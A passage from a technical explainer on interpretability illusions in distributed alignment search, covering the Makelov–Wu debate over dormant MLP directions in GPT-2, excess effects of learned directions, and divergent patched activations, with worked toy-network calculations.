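They trained DAS to find a single direction with this effect in each of two places, the hidden activation of the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream after that layer, both at the last word. They tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. The unpatched model's log odds for Mary over John averaged about 3.3. The table gives the average fall in log odds as a percentage of the unpatched value, and the share of cases in which the patched model answered John. A fall of 100 percent means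 that the two names have become equally likely.

| What they patched | MLP: fall in log odds | MLP: answered John | Residual stream: fall in log odds | Residual stream: answered John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The DAS direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the unread part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

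Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in Mary. Replacing only one direction of it removed nearly half of the log odds, lowering the odds in favour of Mary from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, although that part has no effect by itself. This closely resembles the toy network. The two parts of the direction also had similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, near the equal mixture that the theory predicts.

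Measurements of the MLP's output support this. In ordinary runs, the output hardly differed between the two name orders along the direction that affects the later heads. After the patch, it differed strongly and with the opposite sign, so the patch had given the MLP a role in the task that it does not have in ordinary runs.

One direction might be too few to capture what the MLP stores, so the researchers also patched 100, which increased the fall in log odds to 62 percent. The fall shrank to 17 percent when they separated the read and unread parts of those directions and patched them as independent directions. In the residual stream, the same separation changed the fall only slightly, from 190 to 200 percent.

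### Why they accept the residual-stream direction

DAS found both directions with the same training objective. Makelov and colleagues give several reasons for regarding the one in the residual stream as faithful to the model's computation.

- Removing the unread part hardly weakens the patch, as the table shows.
- A different method finds a similar direction. The researchers calculated which change to the residual stream would most shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. The cosine similarity between that direction and the DAS direction was 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions would score about 0.03. Patching along it lowered the log odds by 111.5 percent.
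- The model itself uses the direction to distinguish the two name orders. Activations for the two orders are well separated along it, and the only components whose contributions to it differ with the order are the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the origin of the signal.
- At the last word, whatever earlier layers pass on has to go through the residual stream. The signal can bypass an MLP, but it can't bypass the residual stream.

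The test for an unread part is less exact here than in the MLP because later components use every direction of the residual stream after layer 8. The researchers therefore counted a direction as read only if three of the heads that copy names use it to compute where they attend. These heads read 192 of the 768 dimensions, and other components may read the rest. The evidence that particular heads write to the direction does not depend on this choice, and a changed answer cannot provide such evidence.

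### Why other layers should have such directions

Makelov and colleagues expect the same thing to happen in many models. Suppose that one component writes a premise into the residual stream and another reads it several layers later. Every MLP in between also reads the residual stream, so its hidden activation will probably vary with the premise, and some of that variation will lie along directions that its output matrix maps to zero. The output matrix can also produce any change in the residual stream, including the one that the later component responds to, so changing the hidden activation along some direction would cause that change. The MLP therefore contains both kinds of direction, whether or not it uses the premise.

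They tested this with an untrained MLP whose random weights were scaled so that its outputs were as large as those of the real MLP in layer 8. They trained a DAS direction on its activations, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the log odds even more than patching along the direction in the trained MLP. An MLP's position in the network can therefore be enough for DAS to find a direction with an effect, regardless of what the MLP has learned. In the loan model, DAS might find a "repayment direction" in an MLP even if the information about the repayment bypasses that MLP.

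### Changing where the Eiffel Tower is

The researchers found a stronger version of the effect when they patched facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction in an MLP's hidden activation, at the last word of the subject, so that patching along it would make the model give the source input's answer. For example, if the base input were "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the source input were "The Colosseum is in", the patched model should answer Rome. These patches often succeeded, but replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, and so did patching only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output.

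This has a bearing on model editing, in which a researcher changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. A method called ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes the output matrix W of one MLP in such a way that, for a hidden activation **x**, the output becomes

W**x** + (**b** · **x**)**a**

The vector **a** moves the model towards the new answer, and **b** determines how strongly each activation triggers it. This is called a rank-one edit because it adds the same vector every time, in varying amounts. A patch along a direction **v** has a similar form:

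W**x** + (**v** · (**x**_source − **x**))W**v**

It too adds one fixed vector, W**v**, in an amount that depends on a single measurement of the activation. That measurement can depend on the part of **v** that W maps to zero, even though that part contributes nothing to W**v**.

Makelov and colleagues prove that for every such patch there is a rank-one edit that gives the same MLP output at the patched word. The edit is permanent and also acts at every other word, but in their tests this made almost no difference to the answers. They also found interventions on a single direction that closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the unread part from these interventions, the probability of the new answer rose by less than a thousandth of the maximum possible.

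The result may explain why a rank-one edit to a layer can change a fact that the layer does not seem to store, as Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If the edit can work through a dormant pathway, the fact need not have been stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues don't regard such an edit as spurious, since the purpose of editing is to change the model. But its success doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact.

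### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion, their experiments and their use of the word "illusion".

Their objection to the definition is about the test of removing the unread part. I will call this the null-space test, after the mathematical name for the directions that a matrix maps to zero.

 

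Makelov and colleagues treat a direction as suspect if its effect depends on the part of it that later weights ignore. Wu and colleagues apply this test to h₃ in the toy network and conclude that h₃ fails, even though both sides accept it as the direction that carries x.

The direction h₃ is (0, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Splitting h₃ gives a part that the weights read, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that they ignore, (0, −0.4, 0.8). With the same inputs as before, 1 and 5, the calculation for the part that the weights read goes as follows:

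1. The difference between the two states, (4, 0, 4), measures 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 along (0, 0.4, 0.2).
2. Multiplying (0, 0.4, 0.2) by 0.8 gives (0, 0.32, 0.16).
3. The patched state is (1, 0.32, 1.16), and the output is 0.64 + 1.16 = 1.8.

Patching along h₃ itself raises the output from 1 to 5, so only 0.8 of that 4-point effect seems to remain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the null-space test can reject a good direction.

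The arithmetic is correct, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. The formula uses the direction twice, once to measure the difference and once to move the state, so the effect is multiplied by the square of the length, 0.2, which accounts for the entire loss. Rescaled to length 1, the direction is (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the difference along it is 1.79. The patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8). The output is then 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so the accepted direction passes the test with its full effect.

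The original code rescales the two parts, as a footnote in the reply mentions. This removes the apparent illusion, although the footnote claims that it makes the illusion even larger. Rescaling raises the product in the reply's formula for the lost effect from 3.2 to 8, but that product equals the lost effect only when the two parts add up to the original direction, and after rescaling they no longer do.

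This step of the reply therefore fails, but the corrected test doesn't help in the toy network either. The output reads only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so any direction that has an effect turns into that one when its unread part is removed. This includes the diagonal of h₁ and h₂, which also passes with an output of 5. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's output matrix reads 768 directions, so the test can distinguish between them, and the drop from 46.7 to 13.5 percent is not caused by a failure to rescale.

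### Variation along unread directions

Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on that calculation. The activations that real inputs produce will usually vary along directions that later weights ignore, because nothing in training prevents it. A direction that represents a premise may therefore include a component that has no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues agree that the situation in the MLPs will be common, but consider it a fact about the geometry of representations. They would see such cases, if substantiated, as evidence of "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

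They are right that an unread part is not in itself a defect, but a direction can have one and still pass the rescaled test. Suppose the patched direction is exactly the one along which the premise moves the MLP's activation. Patching along it reproduces the whole movement, and patching along only its read part reproduces everything the output matrix passes on. The MLP's output is therefore the same in both cases, however large the unread part is. The DAS direction in GPT-2's MLP fails because it differs from the direction in which the change in name order moves the activation. The whole-activation patch transfers that movement, and its effect was −8 percent.

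Whether "illusion" is the right word depends partly on the question. The MLP patch shows something about what a model could be made to do, but it does not explain why the model refused a loan, because a pathway that carries nothing on ordinary loan applications had no part in the refusal.

### How strong the experiments are

The objections to the experiments are stronger. In the name-order task, the MLP direction had an IIA of 4.2 percent, while the unpatched model got about 92 percent of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the search had found nothing. In their work on Alpaca, by comparison, scores were around 85 percent even on inputs unlike the training data. An investigator who ranked sites by IIA would have chosen the residual stream and dismissed the MLP.

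They also criticise the percentage fall in log odds. If a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the log odds fall by about 50 percent, although nothing of interest has changed. That is true, but the models in this experiment started from log odds of about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7 percent is substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a single MLP that removed half of the log odds would matter even if it rarely changed the answer on its own. The low IIA shows that this patch would probably not have misled a careful user of DAS, but not that the patch had no effect or that its effect came from a pathway the model normally uses.

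Another objection is that differences between activations are weak evidence about causes. This weakens the evidence from the plots that show the unread part varying more than the read part, but the main evidence comes from patches, which are interventions.

The factual-recall experiment is more open to criticism. The researchers trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it could overfit. The causal model was also trivial, since it always returns the answer to the source input. Wu and colleagues say that many directions could satisfy such a model without explaining anything. Both criticisms are fair if the experiment is meant to show how DAS misleads people who use it properly. They matter less for the link with model editing, because ROME also changes one fact at a time.

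Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment and got results that agreed with the original ones, with an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP. They then tested seven places within each layer and found that the signal emerges mainly from the attention part of layer 8. The IIA rose from 11 percent at that layer's input to 48 percent at the attention output and 69 percent at the end of the layer. No single attention head in the layer scored above zero, so the signal seems to be spread over many heads. The two teams agree about where GPT-2 Small tracks name order but disagree about how to describe the MLP direction.

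### Rotating the toy network

Both sides also agree that the toy network does not determine which of its directions is the real one. The three hidden numbers are coordinates, and rotating the axes gives different coordinates for the same states. Makelov and colleagues give a rotation in which the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ becomes an axis, here called d₁. The table shows how each coordinate depends on the input and how much weight it has in the output.

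| Coordinate | Value for input x | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 | disconnected |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 | dormant |
| h₃ | x | 1 | carries x |
| d₁ | 0.71x | 1.41 | carries x |
| d₂ | −1.22x | 0 | disconnected |
| d₃ | 0 | 1.73 | dormant |

The network computes the same function in both descriptions. But in the rotated one, the diagonal carries x to the output, so it is now the faithful direction. The old h₃ is now the illusory direction, because it is a mixture of the disconnected d₂ and the dormant d₃.

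Wu and colleagues use a simpler rotation that involves only h₁ and h₂ and makes the output x − x + x. Patching the first term from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and patching the last term gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. They conclude that the network has more than one correct causal abstraction, because x can be aligned with either term. Additional interventions, such as patching the middle term, might rule out some of the candidates, but Wu and colleagues expect several correct abstractions to remain in any sufficiently complex network.

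The same ambiguity could arise in GPT-2. The MLP in layer 8 may take no part in the task, or it may contain two directions that both carry the name order and whose effects cancel, in which case a patch along one of them would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the second description fits their results, and that other researchers have found whole components that partly counteract each other, but they consider it less likely. Directions with strong effects that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and the random MLP had an equally effective direction without having learned anything. If every MLP between two communicating components has such a direction, it would also be surprising if all of them took part in the task, since most components play no significant role in the tasks that researchers have traced.

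Their answer to the rotation is that the parts of a real transformer are not interchangeable coordinates. In GPT-2, the residual stream corresponds to h₃, and the MLP's hidden activation contains the counterparts of h₁ and h₂. Exchanging the faithful and illusory directions would require mixing values from inside the MLP with values from the residual stream. Attention heads appear to move information about the text, while MLPs appear to contribute to the recall of facts, so an explanation in mixed coordinates would probably be more complicated and less principled.

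This is a good reason to prefer one description, but not a proof. Makelov and colleagues say that it assumes model components are meaningful units, and that without this assumption the case for calling the MLP direction illusory is much weaker. The assumption is easier to defend in GPT-2 than in the toy network because there is independent evidence about what each component does. An investigator of the loan model would need the same kind of evidence, for example that the same components read the repayment and write to the patched direction.

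Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream and checking the directions it finds with evidence other than the model's answers. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first recommendation and adds another safeguard by choosing subspaces that share as little information as possible, regardless of how strongly a patch affects the output. In the toy network, this would exclude the diagonal, because h₃ also reveals x, and h₃ itself, because h₁ also reveals x. It would favour the direction (1, 0, 1). All ordinary states lie along that direction, so patching it is the same as patching the whole state.

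Working in the residual stream makes it harder for a patch to open an unused pathway, but does not explain one of the results. Patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept lowered the log odds by 140.7 percent, while patching the entire activation, which includes that direction, lowered them by only 123.6 percent.

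## When part of the state has more effect than all of it

In GPT-2 Small, patching one direction of the residual stream moved the answer further than patching the entire activation. The same happens in many other experiments with DAS. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built *CausalGym*, a benchmark of grammatical tasks for comparing methods that locate information inside language models. On a typical task, DAS scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) report that patching a direction for the opinion in a movie review recovers 109.8 percent of the total effect, while replacing the whole activation at the same site recovers exactly 100 percent.

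Suppose a whole-state patch at some site in the loan model raises the log odds by 1.0, and a patch on one learned "repayment direction" at the same site raises them by 2.0. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that patching part of an activation can have more effect than patching all of it, even when the part doesn't isolate anything better. In their experiments, most of the extra effect came from the objective used to train the direction. The larger effect in the loan model therefore does not by itself show that the direction isolates the repayment, or that the rest of the activation holds something that works against it.

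### Why the effects of the parts add up

Their argument treats the log odds as changing in a straight line between the base and source activations. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation. Let *w* be the gradient, a vector that gives, for each number in the activation, how fast the log odds rise as that number increases. Then, approximately,

effect of the whole-state patch = *w* · Δ

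effect of a patch along a direction *d* = (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A patch along *d* moves the activation by *d* · Δ in that direction, and each unit of movement changes the log odds by *w* · *d*, so the total change is the product in the second line.

If we divide the activation into perpendicular directions, the patches along them add up to the whole change Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole-state patch. One patch can have a larger effect than the whole-state patch only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

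In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, the activation has two numbers. The premise changes only the first number, so Δ = (1, 0). The log odds respond equally to both numbers, so *w* = (1, 1).

1. The whole-state patch has an effect of 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1.
2. The most effective direction lies halfway between Δ and *w*, at (0.924, 0.383).
3. The difference between the activations measures 0.924 along it, so the patch adds 0.924 × (0.924, 0.383) = (0.854, 0.354).
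4. The log odds rise by 0.854 + 0.354, or 1.207 before rounding.
5. A patch along the perpendicular direction would add (0.146, −0.354), which lowers the log odds by 0.207.

The two patches add up to (1, 0), and their effects add up to 1. But the more effective direction also moves the second number by 0.354, although the premise doesn't change that number. The direction (1, 0) isolates the premise perfectly here, but its effect is only 1, so a search for the largest effect would return a direction that isolates the premise less well.

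In this example, the perpendicular part has a negative effect only because it undoes the change in the second number, not because anything in the activation counteracts the premise. If *w* is (0, 1) instead, the log odds don't depend on the premise through this activation, and the best direction becomes the diagonal from the dormant-pathway argument.

| Gradient | Whole-state patch | Most effective direction | Perpendicular direction |
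|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.207 | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and *w*. If the whole-state patch has a positive effect, then

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This ratio is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. Large angles are common in language models because two prompts usually differ in many ways that have little to do with the two answers being compared. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output on tasks with two fixed answers. At that angle, a single direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation.

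A learned direction has to work for many pairs of prompts, so the relevant measure is its average effect, *d*ᵀ*Md*, where the matrix *M* is the average of ½(*w*Δᵀ + Δ*w*ᵀ) over the pairs. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of *M* are the highest and lowest average effects that any single direction can have, and the eigenvalues add up to the average effect of the whole-state patch. The model and the prompts determine this range, and the training objective determines where in it the learned direction falls.

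### How the training objective produces the excess

DAS usually trains on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched model assigns to the desired answer. The implementation of DAS in *MIB* (2025) uses this loss, but the definition that Geiger and colleagues gave in 2023 allows any differentiable measure of error.

Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the desired answer has a probability of 1. On the source prompt, the loan model's log odds of +1.5 give Yes about 82 percent of the probability on the two answers. The cross-entropy over those two answers is 0.20. A direction that pushed the log odds to +4.0 would raise the probability to 98 percent and lower the cross-entropy to 0.02. Training therefore favours that direction over one that reproduces the model's response to "early".

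Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks, including grammatical agreement, movie reviews, facts about cities and the GPT-2 name task. They used fourteen models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model and task, they trained a single direction in the activation after the last layer at the final position, where patching the whole state gives exactly the total effect. They started from the same three random directions for each objective and measured the results on test pairs.

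| Training objective | Effect of the learned direction |
|---|---|
| Make the source's answer as probable as possible (cross-entropy) | median of 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model |
| Match each pair's total effect (squared error) | median deviation of 3.0 percent from the total effect |

When trained with cross-entropy, the direction exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task where they had found that some direction could. Since only the objective differed, this is strong evidence that the objective causes the excess. On tasks with two fixed answers, the angle they measured before training also predicted the largest possible effect, with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6 percent depending on the model. This check excludes Gemma-2-9B, which compresses its final scores, making the straight-line approximation less accurate.

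A change of noun does not seem to explain why the direction has more effect than the whole activation. Some of *CausalGym*'s pairs on singular and plural subjects change the noun as well as the number, for example from "senators" to "minister". If the change of noun favoured the base answer, it would lower the log odds, and a direction that carried only the number would rightly have more effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that changed only the number. The learned directions still had 1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs, and changing only the noun had no effect on average.

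Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the excess either. In all 13 models tested, directions trained on some of the name task's sentence templates exceeded the total effect on the remaining templates. This kind of test can detect a direction fitted to the peculiarities of its training examples, but not one that pushes every answer too far in the same way. The excess often disappeared on prompts with a different grammatical construction, mainly in cases where even the most effective direction from the training prompts no longer exceeded the total effect.

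A single direction can also have less than the total effect. In a version of the name task with twenty names, each pair of names has its own gradient, and no single direction works for every pair. Cross-entropy directions reached 0.15 to 0.23 times the total effect. Training 16 directions together raised this to between 1.13 and 1.60 times. A method that falls below the total effect with one direction can therefore still exceed it with several.

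### More effect at most sites, partly through attention

In earlier layers, a whole-state patch at one position usually moves the answer by less than the total effect, so an investigator has to measure its effect at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for up to 78 tasks in six small models, at every second layer. At 16,489 of the 18,221 sites reached by the difference between the prompts, patching the subspace found by cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 of the total effect.

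The movie review with "sweet" and "cherished" has one of the larger gaps. At layer 10, most of the information has already left the verb's position, and patching the whole state there produces only 0.09 of the total effect on the log odds, while patching just the learned direction produces 0.86. Someone who saw only the second number would conclude that the model's judgement of the film still depends heavily on the verb at this layer.

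A whole-state patch at a single position might miss an effect that appears only in combination with another position. The researchers therefore also patched each site together with one other part of the sentence, measured how much the site added, and kept the combination with the largest effect. DAS still had a significantly larger effect at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect even in its best combination, but patching the learned direction did. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 0.04 of the total effect.

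Much of the excess depends on attention. An attention head weights each earlier position by how well the activation there matches the head's query, and a patch can change that match. The researchers repeated each patch while holding the attention weights at their values in the base run. Summed across sites, this removed 58 percent of the excess of DAS patches over whole-state patches, but only 10 percent of the effect of the whole-state patches.

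The explanation is the same as in the earlier two-number example, except that the gradient is of the attention score instead of the log odds. Suppose a head's attention to position 7 in the loan prompt depends on a direction along which "late" and "early" don't differ. Replacing the whole activation then barely changes this attention. Replacing only the part along a direction that mixes this one with the difference between the words can raise the attention, so that the final position takes in much more from position 7 than it would for either prompt. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 89 percent of the learned direction's effect at "cherished" but none of it at the last activation, where no attention follows.

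Inside the network, too, the size of the effect depends on the training objective. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the total effect, patching those directions had more effect than patching the whole state, by a median of 0.09 of the total effect, because most sites carry only part of the total effect. Directions trained to match the effect of patching the whole state at the same site had close to that effect.

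An investigator can produce the excess without training a direction. One method takes the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, and another uses the average gradient. Outside the name task, patches along these two directions had 0.88 and 0.93 times the summed effect of the whole-state patches, while patches along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect. The excess appears when a direction combines the difference between the prompts with whatever the output is sensitive to.

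### What this changes about CausalGym

*CausalGym* compares seven methods on 29 tasks in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It scores each method by taking the largest effect at any part of the sentence in each layer, then averaging these effects over the layers. It also reports scores for whole-state patching, which Arora and colleagues describe as far more expressive than the methods they compare. Yet the published scores for DAS are higher than those for whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The other six methods score higher than whole-state patching in 112 of 1,740 comparisons.

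Part of that contrast comes from an error in the released code. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the code swaps the positions of the base and source words, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected this in the five models they re-ran, the effects of simple classifiers and the difference between averages rose almost to the level of whole-state patching. The effect of DAS remained well above that level on all 19 tasks.

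DAS might still have outperformed whole-state patching because it patched a better part of the sentence in each layer. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's measurements in six models and patched the whole state at the places where DAS did best. This had about the same effect as patching it at the places that were best for whole-state patching. DAS therefore did better because of the direction it patched rather than the place.

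At least one conclusion from the benchmark still holds. One task uses sentences such as "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught", in which the opening "No" makes "any" acceptable as the next word. Arora and colleagues concluded that Pythia-1b passes the information about negation from "No" to "that", then to "has" and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching shows the same path. But in layers 6 to 8, DAS also finds an effect at "No" of 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while patching the whole state there gives at most 0.06 times. Someone relying on DAS alone could conclude that the model still uses the activation at "No" after it has passed the information on.

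The 109.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues reported for their sentiment direction is weaker evidence of an effect above 100 percent than it seems. It was the best result from many layers, and they tested only a few dozen prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the procedure in the same model and got 114.7 percent, but their uncertainty interval ran from 85 to 137 percent, which includes 100.

Many benchmarks report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which doesn't measure how far a patch moves the log odds and so can fail to show that patching part of the state has more effect than patching all of it. Where the whole-state patch gets some answers wrong, though, this excess effect can make the learned direction look more accurate. DAS had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess.

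### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever someone reports the effect of a learned direction.

1. Measure the effect of a whole-state patch at the same site. Also patch the site together with one other part of the sentence, measure how much the site adds, and use whichever effect is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
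3. If the whole-state patch has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with fixed attention weights. The table shows the results of the check for the movie review, with effects as fractions of the total effect.

| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Ratio | Share of the learned effect lost with fixed attention |
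|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I" before "cherished", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | none | 88% |
| Last activation | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 0% |

The learned direction has about the same effect at "sweet" in layer 8 as the model itself produces there, but its effect at "I" is not evidence that the model uses the activation at that word.

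The check measures only the size of an effect, so a direction the model doesn't use for the premise can pass, and one it does use can have a ratio above 1. In the toy network with three hidden numbers, patching the diagonal has the same effect as patching the whole state. The ratio is 1, so the diagonal passes, even though its effect depends on a dormant direction. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small has a ratio of about 1.14, although Makelov and colleagues have independent evidence that the model uses it to track the order of the names. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to discount the extra effect, but not to reject the direction.

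In the experiments, the whole-state reference covered only the last token of each part of the sentence, together with at most one other part of the same layer. It would miss any effect that the model produces only through three or more parts together, which might make the learned direction seem to exceed the model's own effect when it doesn't. The experiments also used only base models, which lack the further training that makes a model follow instructions.

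The paper is a recent preprint, but Tanyel and Ayvaz verified its first-order algebraic results with Lean, a program that checks proofs. The algebra describes the last activation much better than earlier layers. At 4,894 of the sites inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the first-order approximation, because it uses only the measured effects of two patches.

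### Patched states that no input would produce

Even a patch with an effect of the right size can put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant and colleagues call such states divergent and use a geometric example to show how easily they arise. Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius *r*, and a patch combines the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another. If the first coordinate comes from the rightmost point and the second from the topmost point, the patched activation lies about 1.41*r* from the centre, outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes guarantees that the patched activation stays inside.

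They also compared patched and ordinary activations in language models using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one set must move to match the other. They tested three methods: Boundless DAS; adding the average difference between two groups of activations; and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. All three produced activations that differed from ordinary ones more than ordinary ones differ from each other.

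Many of these differences do no harm. Later layers may not use them, and an unusual value can be harmless even along a direction that the model does use. Suppose later layers of the loan model respond only to whether a certain number is positive. Patching in 0.3 where the base prompt would give 2.0 then does not change the output, even if no prompt with that income gives 0.3.

The harmful cases activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are silent on ordinary inputs and affect the output only after the patch. Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction is one example. Grant and colleagues construct another with a network that turns four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, into three hidden units and replaces negative results with zero:

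*u*₁ = max(0, 0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ + 0.5*x*₄ − 0.5)

*u*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − 0.5)

*u*₃ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄)

The network assigns a state to class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two ordinary states. To turn a B state into an A state, the investigator adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

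| State | Hidden units | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A state: (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |
| Second A state: (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A |
| First B state: (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| Second B state: (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| First B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |

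Both patches give the desired answer and the same sums as the ordinary A states. But the first patch works only through *u*₃, which is zero for every ordinary state. An investigator who looked only at the answers wouldn't know that the first patch reveals nothing about how the network ordinarily recognises A.

A hidden pathway can also cause problems only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number *c* that represents the context. After the first patch, the network answers A when *c* is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, *u*₃ is inactive, and with the weights in their example the network answers C only if *c* is above 1.25. An experiment in which *c* never rose above 0.7 would show only a change from B to A. The same patch at *c* = 1 would produce C, which neither the premise nor the context would produce on its own. Grant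 and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and note that ruling it out would require testing every possible context. They advise investigators to report how far patched states diverge and to repeat patches in different contexts.

Another of their examples brings back the idea of one part offsetting another. A network computes

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.5*h*₃ + 0.5*h*₄

and *h*₁ always equals *h*₂ on ordinary inputs, so the two cancel. Let the base state be (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives *y* = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives −1. Patching only *h*₂ gives 1 − 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, exactly the source's output. The size of the effect would arouse no suspicion, although the ordinary change from 1 to −1 comes entirely from *h*₃ and *h*₄. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

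### Training patches to stay close to the model

A proposed remedy adds a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to the DAS objective to make patched states resemble ordinary ones. If a patch is meant to change the repayment to early and keep the income at 40,000, the investigator averages the activations from real prompts with early repayment and that income. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched activation and this average.

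Grant and colleagues first tried this on the language model and price-comparison task that Wu and colleagues used for Boundless DAS. With a small weight on the penalty, the patched activations became more like ordinary ones and the IIA didn't fall. They then used artificial data with ten classes to test a modified penalty that applies only to the directions that carry the causal model's variables. When they replaced the usual objective with this penalty alone, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 and the IIA went from 0.997 to 0.999.

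The penalty helped mainly on classes left out of training, where the directions trained with it were more accurate. Across these experiments, directions with less divergence in training were also more accurate on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy. The evidence for this accuracy gain comes only from small artificial networks. In the language model, the penalty reduced divergence, but the experiment did not show that the resulting directions describe the model better.

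The average can also be a poor target, because an average of ordinary states need not be an ordinary state. In the network with three hidden units, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero for this state, so the network would assign it to class B. A patch can therefore move closer to the average without moving closer to any state the model ordinarily produces. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

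*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (Bao et al., 2026) changes the target for the output instead. Its method, CDAS, makes the same kind of patch as DAS, but trains the direction so that the patched model's probabilities for every possible next token match those of the source run. It measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In the loan example, a direction that made Yes 98 percent likely would score worse on this measure than one that matched the source run's 82 percent, but better on cross-entropy.

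Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this objective. At the last activation it removed most of the excess, with a median effect of 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model. Individual tasks ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times the total effect, because a direction that gives the best match over the whole vocabulary may not give the right log odds for two particular answers.

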